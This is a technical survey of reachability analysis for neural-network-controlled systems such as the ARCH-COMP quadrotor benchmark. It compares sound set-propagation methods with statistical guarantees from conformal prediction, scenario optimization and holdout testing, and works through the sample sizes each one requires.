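# Statistical and data-driven reachability for neural network control systems

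## Reachable sets of neural control loops and the two kinds of guarantee

Reachability analysis is a branch of control theory and computer science that studies which states a system can enter, given its possible starting states and disturbances. Engineers use it to check safety, since a system cannot collide if none of its reachable states is a collision. The analysis has become harder as neural networks have begun to steer drones, cars and walking robots, because an engineer cannot tell how a vehicle will behave by inspecting the thousands of fitted parameters in a network. Two families of methods address this problem. Sound methods compute with sets of states and aim to prove a result that covers every trajectory of a mathematical model. Statistical methods run or record many trajectories and produce a set that a new trajectory will stay inside with a stated probability.

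### The control loop and its reachable sets

A neural control loop consists of a physical system, the plant, and a neural network that repeatedly sets the plant's inputs. A standard example is the quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, from the yearly ARCH competition, in which research groups run their verification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes it with n = 12 state variables: three each for position, velocity, the angles of roll, pitch and yaw, and the rates at which those angles change. The controller is small by current standards, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

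One cycle of the loop lasts 0.1 seconds. At its start the sensors measure the state xₖ. From this measurement the network computes three numbers, one of which acts on the vertical velocity and the other two on the roll and pitch rates. The loop holds these inputs fixed for the rest of the cycle while the quadrotor moves according to its equations of motion, in which velocities multiply rotation rates and the sines and cosines of the angles. The quadrotor is then in a new state xₖ₊₁, the sensors measure again, and the network computes new inputs. Network and plant together amount to a single map Φ:

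xₖ₊₁ = Φ(xₖ, dₖ)

Here dₖ stands for any disturbance during the cycle, such as wind. The quadrotor benchmark happens to have none.

In the benchmark, each of the quadrotor's three positions and three velocities may start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while the angles and rotation rates start at zero, so the initial set X₀ is a six-dimensional box. The reachable set Rₖ contains every state the quadrotor can be in after k cycles, from any start in X₀ and under any admissible disturbance. The sequence R₀, R₁, …, R_K is called the flowpipe. Authors also use this word for a sequence of computed sets meant to contain the true ones. The horizon K is the number of cycles the analysis covers, which for the quadrotor is 50, or five seconds.

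A safety specification makes reachability a yes-or-no question. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) distinguishes an avoid property, under which no trajectory may enter a set of unsafe states, from a reach property, under which every trajectory must arrive in a goal set. The quadrotor's specification is a reach property with an added condition. From a starting altitude of at most 0.4, the quadrotor must climb to between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay in that range up to the horizon.

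### How a sound method propagates a set, and why the set grows

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that computing Rₖ exactly is intractable for a nonlinear plant under neural control. A sound method therefore computes a larger set Sₖ of some simple shape, such as a box or a zonotope (a symmetric polytope whose image under a linear map is easy to compute). In each cycle, the method first bounds the network's output over all states in Sₖ and then moves the set through the plant's equations with the input held constant, as *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes. Where a function is too complicated to compute a set's image exactly, the method substitutes a simpler function qₖ and adds a set Eₖ that is certain to contain the error. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev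 Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, write the step as Sₖ₊₁ = qₖ(Sₖ) ⊕ Eₖ ⊇ Φ(Sₖ), where ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. Soundness follows by induction, since S₀ contains R₀, and if Sₖ contains Rₖ, then Sₖ₊₁ contains Φ(Sₖ), which contains Φ(Rₖ) = Rₖ₊₁.

Sₖ₊₁ also contains states that no trajectory reaches, and the next cycle has to treat them as reachable. In a feedback loop, the resulting error can grow with every cycle. For example, a plant may have one state variable, xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ, and a controller that applies uₖ = −xₖ/2. Every cycle halves the deviation, so the interval from −1 to 1 shrinks to the interval from −½ to ½. A method that bounds x and u separately, without accounting for u's dependence on x, must allow for x = 1 together with u = ½, and gets the interval from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten cycles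 the true interval is about a thousand times narrower than at the start, and the computed one is more than fifty times wider. Akinwande and colleagues note that passing plain boxes from step to step likewise discards correlations between coordinates and across time. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) carries symbols around the loop to keep the linear part of the dependence. The shape of the enclosing set adds further error. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area, and a set that keeps rotating incurs this kind of error repeatedly. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) calls the accumulation the wrapping effect and finds it more pronounced with a network in the loop. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems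 with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) listed it among the field's open questions, and it remains a problem. In Sasaki and colleagues' report, the tool CORA's enclosure for a spacecraft-docking problem grows explosively over 40 seconds, although the simulated trajectories look stable. The tool JuliaReach can prove the quadrotor's specification only from a starting box a hundred times narrower in each direction, though two other tools can prove it from the full box.

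### The two guarantees

S denotes the whole sequence of computed sets S₀, …, S_K, D the set of admissible disturbances, and τ a trajectory x₀, …, x_K. "τ ∈ S" means that x_k is in S_k at every step k.

| | Sound guarantee | Statistical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| In words | Every trajectory of the model stays in the set. | With confidence 1 − δ, a new trajectory drawn from distribution P stays in the set with probability at least 1 − ε. |
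| In symbols | τ ∈ S for every x₀ ∈ X₀ and all disturbances in D | Pᴺ( P(τ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ |
| Starting point | A model Φ, with bounds X₀ and D | A distribution P and N independent trajectories from it |

A sound tool that checks a specification against its enclosures has only two possible outcomes. If the enclosures satisfy the specification, the result is a proof. Otherwise, the result is "unknown", which Xie and Alanwar stress carries no information, because it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones with loose enclosures.

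The statistical guarantee contains two probabilities, one inside the other, and needs more unpacking.

P describes how often each kind of trajectory occurs. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, build it by placing one probability distribution on the initial states and another on the disturbances. The quadrotor benchmark supplies a box of starting states but no distribution over it, so an analyst who wants a statistical guarantee has to add one, for instance by treating every start in the box as equally likely. Under that uniform distribution, the chance that all six free coordinates fall in the top tenth of their ranges is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the controller failed only from that corner of the box, a set with ε = 0.01 could leave out every failure and still satisfy the guarantee. CROWN-Reach, another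 tool in the competition, did find a violation from a corner. It refuted the specification of one double-pendulum controller with a simulation that started exactly at a corner of the initial box, although this does not show that the violations were confined to that corner.

The inner probability concerns the next flight. ε is the miss probability, so with ε = 0.01, in the long run at most one new flight in a hundred leaves S at any step. If S contains no unsafe states, a flight can only become unsafe by leaving S, so the probability of an unsafe flight is at most ε. The miss probability does not measure how far a flight strays from S or how badly it ends.

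The outer probability concerns the data. The analyst computes S from N randomly drawn flights, and if all of them happen to be mild, S will be too small. δ bounds the chance that the miss probability of S exceeds ε. If δ = 0.001 and a thousand laboratories each draw their own flights and follow the same procedure, on average at most one will get a set that exceeds ε, and that laboratory may be unable to tell from its own data. Confidence 1 − δ is therefore a property of the procedure, while coverage 1 − ε is a property of the finished set. The proofs establish how large N must be for given values of ε and δ.

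Independence means that, once P is known, the outcome of one flight gives no information about the next. Twenty flights in the same gusty half hour are not independent if P is supposed to describe a year's weather. Successive states within a single flight do depend on each other, but this does no harm because the whole trajectory counts as one sample. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, treat it as one random vector with n(K + 1) entries, which is 612 for the quadrotor. Some methods need only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition which requires that the order of the trajectories not affect their joint probability.

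Notation varies between papers, and the same letter can mean different things. Dietrich and colleagues use ε as this report does but write β for what is δ here. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses δ for the probability that the new trajectory falls outside the set, and K for the number of calibration points rather than the horizon. Hashemi and colleagues set δ = 1 − ε, so their δ is the coverage and should be close to 1. The survey and Hashemi and colleagues also state their main guarantee as a single probability over the data and the new trajectory together, which is a weaker kind of guarantee for any one computed set.

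Papers can be inconsistent in their wording as well as their notation. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for analysing generative models, restates a theorem that Devonport and Arcak published in 2019, with ε and δ in the same roles as here: the computed set contains, with probability at least 1 − δ, a smallest set of probability 1 − ε. The next sentence describes the computed set as containing the true reachable set with probability 1 − δ, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Reachable states with a total probability of up to ε may still lie outside the computed set, and they may be the ones an engineer most wants to know about.

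### What each guarantee takes as given

If the model is right, the sound guarantee is stronger, because it implies the statistical one with ε = 0 and δ = 0 for every distribution P that respects the bounds X₀ and D. No finite number of simulations can establish the sound guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the model. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to the map Φ, which in their case advances a continuous-time plant in discrete computational steps. Extending a certificate to the continuous motion requires a bound on the discretization error at each step and an enclosure for the times between steps.

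The model also includes assumptions about the loop's timing. In the 2026 competition, the tool immrax analysed the benchmarks as if the network updated its output continuously, whereas the other tools held each output fixed for a control period. For the single pendulum, immrax found that the controller violates its specification, while the three other tools proved that it satisfies the specification. These results are consistent because they concern two different loops. A small change in the model can thus reverse a sound verdict, so a proof is only as useful to an engineer as Φ is accurate for the physical machine.

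The statistical guarantee does not require the system's equations. The trajectories can come from flights of the real aircraft or from a simulator whose workings nobody has written down as formulas, and the network can be any size. Lindemann and colleagues present this as the main attraction, because exhaustive checking runs into computational limits on systems with learned components, while statistical verification can check a large fraction of the system's behaviors with less computation. However, the guarantee depends on the distribution P. If the initial states or winds the quadrotor meets in service occur with frequencies other than those in P, the computed ε is no longer a bound on its miss probability. Hashemi and colleagues point out that a simulator fixes a distribution implicitly, and the deployed system may well follow another. For some disturbances, such as an adversary's actions,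 an engineer may be able to justify a bound but not any probabilities.

The case for accepting a statistical claim is only partly mathematical, so it rests on several kinds of evidence. Proofs establish what follows if the trajectories come independently from P. Simulation studies show how large the resulting sets are and whether fresh trajectories stay inside them as often as the proofs guarantee. Benchmark comparisons run statistical and sound tools on the same plants. None of this can establish that P matches the flights an aircraft will actually make. For that question, the useful sources are certification cases in which an authority approved a control system partly on simulation statistics, the written rules that now apply to machine learning, and engineers' testimony about which claims they would sign.

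## Proofs of coverage from sampled trajectories

A proof of coverage relates the number of recorded flights N to the miss probability ε and the risk δ of an unrepresentative sample. Split conformal prediction, scenario optimization and the holdout method come from different fields, but their proofs all use the same binomial calculation, which is easiest to follow when the analyst chooses only one number.

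### One threshold and 59 flights

Suppose an engineer has a predicted path for the quadrotor and scores each flight by its greatest distance from that path. The engineer records N flights and takes the highest score as a threshold q. The computed set is a tube of radius q around the path.

Call a flight extreme if its score is among the highest ε of the scores that P produces. A single extreme flight among the N makes the tube wide enough, because at most a share ε of new flights will then leave it. The tube can only be too narrow if none of the N flights was extreme. Each flight has probability 1 − ε of not being extreme, and since the flights are independent, the probabilities multiply. To keep the risk of a bad draw below δ, the engineer needs

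(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 flights are enough. This number does not depend on the state dimension, the horizon or the size of the neural network. Because δ enters through its logarithm, 405 flights are enough to reduce it from 0.05 to one in a billion. Improving coverage takes many more flights, and reducing ε only tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005, requires 598 with δ still at 0.05.

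The argument requires the engineer to fix the path and the score before looking at the N flights. A path fitted to those flights would lie closer to them than to new flights.

### Split conformal prediction

If the threshold is the highest score, a single unusual flight can make the tube very wide. Conformal prediction allows a lower score to be the threshold. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the split version, in which the analyst fits a predictor on training trajectories, computes the scores of N separate calibration trajectories and sorts them from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The final set contains every trajectory whose score does not exceed the threshold.

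The proof uses only exchangeability, which makes a new score equally likely to take any of the N + 1 possible positions among the calibration scores. With N = 100 and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 96th-smallest score, which is the fifth-largest. A new flight's score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five of all 101 scores, which has probability 5/101, just under 5%. The 5% guarantee can be met with as few as 19 calibration flights.

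However, that probability, called marginal coverage, is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. The engineer has only one, and the coverage of the resulting reachable set may be higher or lower than the average. Dietrich and colleagues give the distribution of this coverage. For continuous scores and these numbers, it is a beta distribution with parameters 96 and 5 and a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Huang and colleagues calculate that coverage falls below 95% for 43.6% of calibration sets.

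The argument about extreme flights explains this figure. The fifth-largest score is too low a threshold whenever at most four of the 100 flights were extreme. The probability of at most k extreme flights among N is the binomial sum

B(k; N, ε) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i flights from N. For k = 4 the sum is 0.436. Choosing a higher-ranked score reduces the risk:

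| Threshold, N = 100 | Average coverage | Chance that realized coverage is below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth-largest score | 95.0% | 43.6% |
| Fourth-largest | 96.0% | 25.8% |
| Third-largest | 97.0% | 11.8% |
| Second-largest | 98.0% | 3.7% |
| Largest | 99.0% | 0.6% |

Training-conditional coverage holds for the realized set with confidence 1 − δ. To obtain it, the analyst finds the largest k for which B(k; N, ε) is at most δ and uses the score ranked k + 1 from the top. With δ = 0.05 and 100 flights, that is the second-largest score. The resulting set is larger than marginal coverage requires, but the difference shrinks as N grows. With 1,000 flights, the rule uses roughly the 39th-largest score, while marginal coverage would require only the 50th-largest. An engineer who computes one reachable set to certify one aircraft needs training-conditional coverage. Huang and colleagues point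 out that many papers applying conformal prediction to planning and forecasting prove only marginal coverage.

### Scenario optimization

Scenario optimization finds the shape and size of a set together from the same data, whereas conformal prediction adjusts the size of a set whose shape the analyst has already chosen. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) introduced the method for designing controllers that must satisfy infinitely many constraints. It draws N constraints at random and enforces only those. *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization* (Devonport and Arcak) applied the method to reachability, where each sampled state adds the constraint that the set must contain that state.

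The algorithm draws N starting states, inputs and disturbances, simulates the system up to a chosen time and records the N final states. It then solves a convex optimization problem to find the smallest ellipsoid that contains them. An axis-aligned box requires almost no optimization, since its faces lie at the smallest and largest sampled values of each coordinate.

A fitted set needs more samples than a single threshold because it can adapt to the data more freely. The number of support samples, meaning samples whose removal would change the solution, measures this freedom. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, each of which touches a sample, so it has at most 2n support samples. In general, a convex problem with p free parameters has at most p support samples. A new state falls outside the set fitted to N samples only if it would be a support sample when the set is refitted to all N + 1.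 Since the N + 1 samples are exchangeable, the probability that the new state falls outside is at most p/(N + 1).

That result is again only an average over draws. For the realized set, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove

Pᴺ( miss probability > ε ) ≤ B(p − 1; N, ε)

The proof starts with problems that have exactly p support samples with probability 1. In such a problem, the solution for all N samples is also the solution for some p of them, and the other N − p fall inside the set. If the solution for p samples has miss probability α, the others all fall inside with probability (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵖ. Because exactly one group of p samples supports the solution, the probabilities for all possible groups must add up to 1. Only one distribution of α meets this condition for every N, and under it α ≤ a has probability aᵖ. Integrating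 (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵖ against this distribution over α > ε and adding up the groups gives the probability that the solution's miss probability exceeds ε, which is exactly the binomial sum. For problems with fewer support samples, this probability is at most the binomial sum.

The formula is the same as for ranked scores, with p in place of k + 1. Fitting a box with 24 parameters therefore needs at most as many samples as setting a threshold at the 24th-largest score.

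The quadrotor's state has 12 dimensions, so a box around it at one time step has 24 parameters, and an ellipsoid has n(n + 1)/2 + n = 90. The binomial sum has to be solved for N numerically, so engineers often use explicit formulas that slightly overestimate N. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) gives N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p). By this formula, the box needs 40 × (3.0 + 24), or about 1,080 samples. Devonport and Arcak replace the factor 2 with e/(e − 1), about 1.58.

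| Samples needed at ε = δ = 0.05 | Box (p = 24) | Ellipsoid (p = 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 2 | 1,080 | 3,720 |
| Factor e/(e − 1) | 855 | 2,943 |
| Binomial sum | about 650 | about 2,100 |

All these counts are valid, and the lower ones come from tighter calculations without stronger assumptions. The original bound was much looser. A strip in the plane has three parameters, and Campi and Garatti show that the narrowest strip around 1,650 points contains 99% of the probability with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵. For the same strip, the original bound gives a meaningless confidence of −47.4.

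The number of parameters grows quickly if an analyst fits a separate box at every step. The quadrotor's 50 steps would involve 1,200 parameters, and the factor-2 formula would require about 48,000 flights. A score that covers all time steps avoids this growth.

In practice, the sets often cover more than their guarantee requires. Devonport and Arcak tested theirs on a powered leg brace that helps its wearer stand up from a chair in 3.5 seconds. The model has six states and 12 parameters that depend on the wearer's weight, which could vary by 5%. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, their formula required 1,510 samples for an ellipsoid and 1,036 for one aligned with the coordinate axes. They then checked the sets at three points in time with 46,052 further samples. Between 0.2% and 0.7% fell outside, well below the permitted 5%. Simulating the first 1,510 samples took 76 minutes, and fitting the ellipsoid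 took 24 seconds.

The theorem assumes independent samples and a convex problem, and it holds for any distribution P and any dynamics. It also applies when the parameters describe something other than a box. *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses it to fit a surrogate model together with an error band around its output. Convexity is the more restrictive assumption, since the reachable set of a nonlinear loop may be curved, hollow or in several pieces. *Nonconvex scenario optimization for data-driven reachability* (Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak, 2024) extends the method to such sets. One version of the proof counts the support samples after the fit, which means removing each sample in turn and solving the problem again. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) notes this requirement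 and uses fresh test data as an alternative.

### The holdout method

The holdout method works on any finished set, however it was produced. The analyst draws M fresh trajectories and counts the k that leave the set, called misses. If the true miss probability were e, the probability of k or fewer misses would be B(k; M, e), which falls as e rises. The method rules out every e for which this probability is below δ, and the largest remaining e is the upper bound on the miss probability.

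With no misses, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/M), and 59 trajectories again establish ε = 0.05 at 95% confidence. Establishing the same ε takes 93 trajectories if there is one miss and 124 if there are two. M has to be fixed in advance, because an analyst who stops testing as soon as the count looks good has a risk of error higher than δ.

The proof holds for nonconvex sets and any number of shape parameters, but the method only tests the set and does not improve it. If the test gives a miss probability of 12%, the estimate is valid but the set is poor. The analyst must then build another set and test it on data not used to build it.

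### Curved sets from Christoffel functions

A Christoffel function is a way to draw a curved boundary around a cloud of sampled states. For a state x, let z(x) be the list of all products of its coordinates up to a chosen degree d. With two coordinates and d = 2, the list is 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂². The moment matrix M̂ is the average of z(xᵢ)z(xᵢ)ᵀ over the samples, and the polynomial

c(x) = z(x)ᵀ M̂⁻¹ z(x)

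is small where samples are dense and large where there are none. The computed set consists of all x for which c(x) stays below a threshold. With d = 1 this set is an ellipsoid. Higher degrees allow holes and separate pieces.

Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability analysis and Support set Estimation with Christoffel Functions*, use the same samples for the moment matrix and for the threshold, which they set at the largest sampled value of c. Their proof rests on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexibly a family of sets can separate points. For polynomials of this kind it is at most C(n + 2d, n), and the theorem requires

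N ≥ (5/ε)( ln(4/δ) + C(n + 2d, n) ln(40/ε) )

For two variables, degree 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the first formula requires 70,307 samples. A second proof, based on a Bayesian variant of the same theory, gave the same guarantee for a chaotic oscillator with 11,000 samples, but the number it requires is not known in advance. For all 12 quadrotor variables, the first formula requires about 1.2 million samples at ε = δ = 0.05, even with degree 2.

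Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi (2023), in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction*, avoid this by treating c as a conformal score. They compute the moment matrix from training samples and the threshold from separate calibration samples, so that ε = 1 − δ^(1/N) regardless of dimension and degree. They also relabel the earlier theorem a conjecture, because its polynomial and threshold depend on the same data. That objection is probably mistaken, since a Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound holds for all sets in the family at once, including one chosen after seeing the samples. Their method is still more sample-efficient. In 1,000 repetitions with 200 calibration points each, the miss rate exceeded 2% only six times.

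Their experiments also show that a set with a coverage guarantee can still be very loose. The reachable set in their example consists of four separate squares. With 2,000 calibration points, every score function they tried had the same ε of about 0.2% at 99% confidence. The false-positive rate, which measures how much unreachable space the set includes, was 49.5% for degree 6, 7.2% for degree 18, and 92.9% for the isolation forest, a standard outlier detector. A set that loose will often overlap with unsafe states, which makes it useless for a safety argument. The coverage guarantee does not bound the geometric error of a sampled set, so that bound needs a separate proof.

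The amount of computation still grows with dimension. For n variables and degree d, the list z(x) has C(n + d, d) entries, and the moment matrix has that many rows and columns. Two variables at degree 10 give 66 entries. Twelve variables give 91 at degree 2, 1,820 at degree 4 and 646,646 at degree 10, where the matrix would have over 400 billion elements. Devonport and colleagues reduce the dimension by projection. For a planar quadrotor model with six states, they compute a reachable set only for horizontal position and altitude.

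Real calibration data may also contain faulty recordings. Tebjou and colleagues prove that if at most m of the calibration points are outliers, the analyst can use the (m + 1)th highest score, though this lowers the confidence in the guarantee. With 2,000 points and up to 5% outliers, the analyst can be 92% confident that the miss probability is below 6%, but only 0.4% confident that it is below 4%. More data does not help if the required limit ε on the miss probability is smaller than the share of outliers.

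### How the three guarantees relate

The same binomial sum appears in each proof, and Dietrich and colleagues work out when the methods can be treated as interchangeable.

The training-conditional guarantee in conformal prediction holds for an error rate that the analyst fixes before seeing the calibration data. An analyst who tests a candidate set on N trajectories, finds k misses, and then reads off the guarantee for a conformal error count of k violates this condition, because k is a result of those data. Lin and Bansal did this in a 2024 paper on neural reachable tubes, and Dietrich and colleagues identify it as an error. In the holdout method, the set already exists, so its miss probability is one unknown number, which k helps to estimate. In conformal prediction, the error rate determines the threshold and therefore the set. If the analyst bases the error rate on k, the data determine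 which of N + 1 possible sets is used, and each of those sets has its own chance of a bad draw.

The fix is to make the guarantee hold for all N + 1 possible counts at once, with a risk of δ/(N + 1) for each, so the total risk is at most δ whichever count occurs. The resulting bound on the miss probability is always larger than the holdout bound, and the paper expresses the difference in quantiles of the beta distribution.

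Their case study measures this difference on the Duffing oscillator, a driven oscillator with two state variables and chaotic motion. It has no neural controller, which matters little for proofs that use only samples. The candidate set is an ellipsoid that scenario optimization fitted to 1,500 samples. With δ = 10⁻⁹ and averages over 50 trials, they obtained:

| Test samples | Holdout bound on ε | Repaired conformal bound on ε |
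|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

The holdout set's volume stayed at 19.5, and the conformal sets' volumes ranged from 19.1 to 19.7. The penalty for choosing the error rate late is therefore modest, about a quarter at the smaller sample size. Leaving it out would still be wrong, because the stated confidence would be unproven.

Conformal prediction and scenario optimization are more closely related. Once the shape of the set is fixed, the scenario problem has one parameter, the threshold. Scenario theory allows the analyst to discard the k highest scores and use the largest remaining score as the threshold, provided that B(k; N, ε) is at most δ. This is the training-conditional rule of conformal prediction, so both methods return the same set with the same guarantee. Dietrich and colleagues prove an equivalence by solving for the sample size and ε jointly.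 They found this calculation too unstable to carry out numerically, so they compare the methods by experiment.

With 72,347 samples, the two sets were almost identical, and each was smaller than the original ellipsoid by 2.6 units of volume. With 1,047 samples and a nominal ε of 0.05, the scenario program discarded six samples and reduced the volume by 0.2, while conformal prediction reduced it by 3.2. The second comparison is unequal because, at the stated confidence, the scenario set is assured 95% coverage and the conformal set only 90%. The sample size of 1,047 was meant to keep the conformal coverage within five percentage points of 95%. The scenario program also used an explicit approximation for k. With the binomial sum itself, both methods could discard 15 samples and would produce the same set.

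Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for a tight bound under minimal assumptions, and scenario optimization when the analyst also needs to find the set. They accept conformal prediction for refining a poor set, but prefer scenario optimization with discarding when the guarantee must hold for the realized set, because they find it needs fewer samples. The first two recommendations follow from the theorems. The claim about fewer samples depends on applying conformal prediction at its marginal error rate, and the advantage disappears when the analyst picks the higher-ranked score.

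### Trajectories from another distribution

In all of these proofs, the next trajectory is another draw from P. Campi and colleagues point out that P may express how much importance the designer attaches to situations rather than how often they occur. In that case, ε is a share of weighted importance rather than a frequency of misses.

Even when P describes real frequencies, it does so only for the conditions under which the data were collected. Huang and colleagues describe a common case in which engineers record trajectories with exploratory inputs before the controller exists and later use them to verify it. A controller that optimizes performance often works at the limits of its inputs and drives the state toward the boundary of the reachable set. When it does, the new trajectories no longer come from P.

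More data from P cannot close this gap. If an engineer simulates a million quadrotor flights with uniformly distributed starting states and uses the highest score as the threshold, ε falls to about three in a million at 95% confidence. A corner of the starting box with a probability of one in a million is still below that ε, so an aircraft that always takes off from there could leave the set every time.

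## Coverage at each time step, over a whole trajectory and over long operation

A set that contains the quadrotor's state at one time step with probability 99% supports a much weaker claim than a flowpipe that contains 99% of whole flights. Suppose an engineer calibrates a separate 99% set for each of 100 steps. If the same 1% of flights miss at every step, the other 99% stay inside throughout. If misses at different steps are independent, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, of flights do. If every flight misses at exactly one step, none do. The engineer cannot tell these cases apart from the per-step percentages, which are the same in all three. The union bound holds however the misses are related, and it limits the probability that a flight misses at least once to the sum of the per-step miss probabilities. Here that sum is 100 × 1% = 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

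### Splitting the error budget

The union bound becomes useful if the engineer requires far more than 99% at each step. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference* (Hashemi, Qin and colleagues, 2023) does this with a surrogate model that predicts a trajectory from its starting state. It treats each state variable at each step as a separate component with its own prediction error, because combining positions and velocities in one error would make little sense. With n state variables and K steps, there are nK components. If each error exceeds its threshold with probability at most ε/(nK), the probability that any of them does is at most nK × ε/(nK) = ε.

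With 12 variables, 50 steps and ε = 0.05, there are 600 components, and each is allowed a miss probability of 1/12,000. The conformal threshold for a component is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − 1/12,000)⌉-th smallest of its N calibration errors, which exists only if N is at least 11,999. The paper's explicit formula gives 23,999, about twice what its exact condition requires. At N = 11,999 every threshold is the largest error observed, so the result is a box with 600 fitted half-widths. Scenario optimization gives the same 5% bound on the average miss probability of such a box, p/(N + 1) = 600/12,000, where p is the number of fitted half-widths. To guarantee 5% for the particular box obtained, with 95% confidence, the binomial sum requires about 12,800 trajectories.

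Hashemi and colleagues do not meet this requirement in their own quadcopter example, which has the same n and K. They plot a flowpipe for ε = 0.01 from 40,000 calibration trajectories, but their condition requires 59,999. With 40,000, the proof supports a miss probability of 1.5% at best.

### One score for the whole trajectory

The alternative is to calibrate once per trajectory. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, reduce the errors at all steps to a single score. Hashemi and colleagues adopted the idea for reachability in their 2024 paper, with one error Rⱼ for each of the nK components:

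R = max(α₁R₁, α₂R₂, …, α_{nK}R_{nK})

Because the weights αⱼ are positive, the largest scaled error is at most q exactly when every Rⱼ is at most q/αⱼ. Staying within these bounds at every step and in every component is therefore a single event, and no union bound is needed. As with any single score, 19 trajectories are enough for 95% marginal coverage, and 59 are enough for 95% training-conditional coverage with 95% confidence.

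| Problem (n = 12) | Trajectories with a split budget | Trajectories with a single score |
|---|---|---|
| K = 50, ε = 0.05 | 11,999 | 19 |
| K = 100, ε = 0.0001 | 11,999,999 | 9,999 |
| K = 4,501, ε = 0.0001 | 540,119,999 | 9,999 |

These are the minimum counts for marginal coverage. For the middle row, Hashemi and colleagues quote 24 million against 10,000. That ratio is about twice the exact one, which is about nK, or 1,200, because it comes from the looser formula.

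A split budget also produces larger sets. Cleaveland and colleagues predicted the paths of simulated pedestrians over 20 steps with a target of 95%. Over 100 trials, the split sets contained 99.5% of whole paths on average, and the single-score sets contained 95.6%. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 over 25 steps, the averages were 99.3% and 95.3%. The single-score regions were smaller in both cases, by a larger proportion for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this larger reduction to the longer tails of the pedestrian errors, because splitting the budget over 20 steps requires the 99.75% quantile of the error at each step, which is far out in such a tail.

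### Choosing the weights

Coverage is valid for any weights the analyst chooses without using the calibration data, but the weights determine the shape and size of the sets. With equal weights, the largest errors set the width at every step. If the typical error grows from 1 centimeter at the first step to 1 meter at the last, the set at the first step also gets a radius of about 1 meter. Equal weights also ignore units, so a threshold of 0.5 would allow errors of 0.5 meters in position and 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) in roll.

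A simple way to scale the errors is to divide each one by its standard deviation over the training trajectories, as Huang and colleagues do. In their test on a linear system with five state variables, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.10 in one component and 0.005 in the others, and leaving out the scaling made the volume of the final set 554 times larger.

The analyst can also optimize the weights. Cleaveland and colleagues look for the weights that minimize the 1 − ε quantile of R. They require the weights to sum to 1, since otherwise setting them all to zero would be optimal. The quantile is the solution of a small linear program, which they replace with its optimality conditions. Some of these conditions require the product of two nonnegative variables to be zero, which makes the whole problem a linear complementarity program. The maximum in R would normally need binary variables,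 but they prove that simple inequalities give the same optimal value. With 50 trajectories and 20 steps, the solver took 0.2 seconds on average.

If C is the minimized quantile, the radius at step t is C/αₜ. Because the weights sum to 1, the reciprocals of the radii sum to 1/C, so the program in effect minimizes the harmonic mean of the radii. Small radii dominate that mean, so a planner who cares most about the wide sets at the end of the horizon might prefer another objective. Hashemi and colleagues instead minimize the sum of the half-widths, adjusting the weights by gradient descent while they train the surrogate model. They then use fresh trajectories to narrow the box. For each component, the new half-width per unit of score is the largest ratio Rⱼ/R in that sample, which leaves the score of every trajectory in the sample unchanged.

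All these weights describe boxes aligned with the state variables and centered on the prediction. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) aligns the box with the directions in which the training errors vary most, centers it on the mean error and scales each direction by its largest training error. The box can then be much smaller when errors in different variables are correlated.

Optimizing the weights takes data away from calibration. In the F-16 study, Cleaveland and colleagues divided 1,000 trajectories between the two tasks. Using 400 trajectories for the weights instead of 100 made the regions slightly smaller but increased the variance of the coverage by about half.

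### The price of a longer horizon

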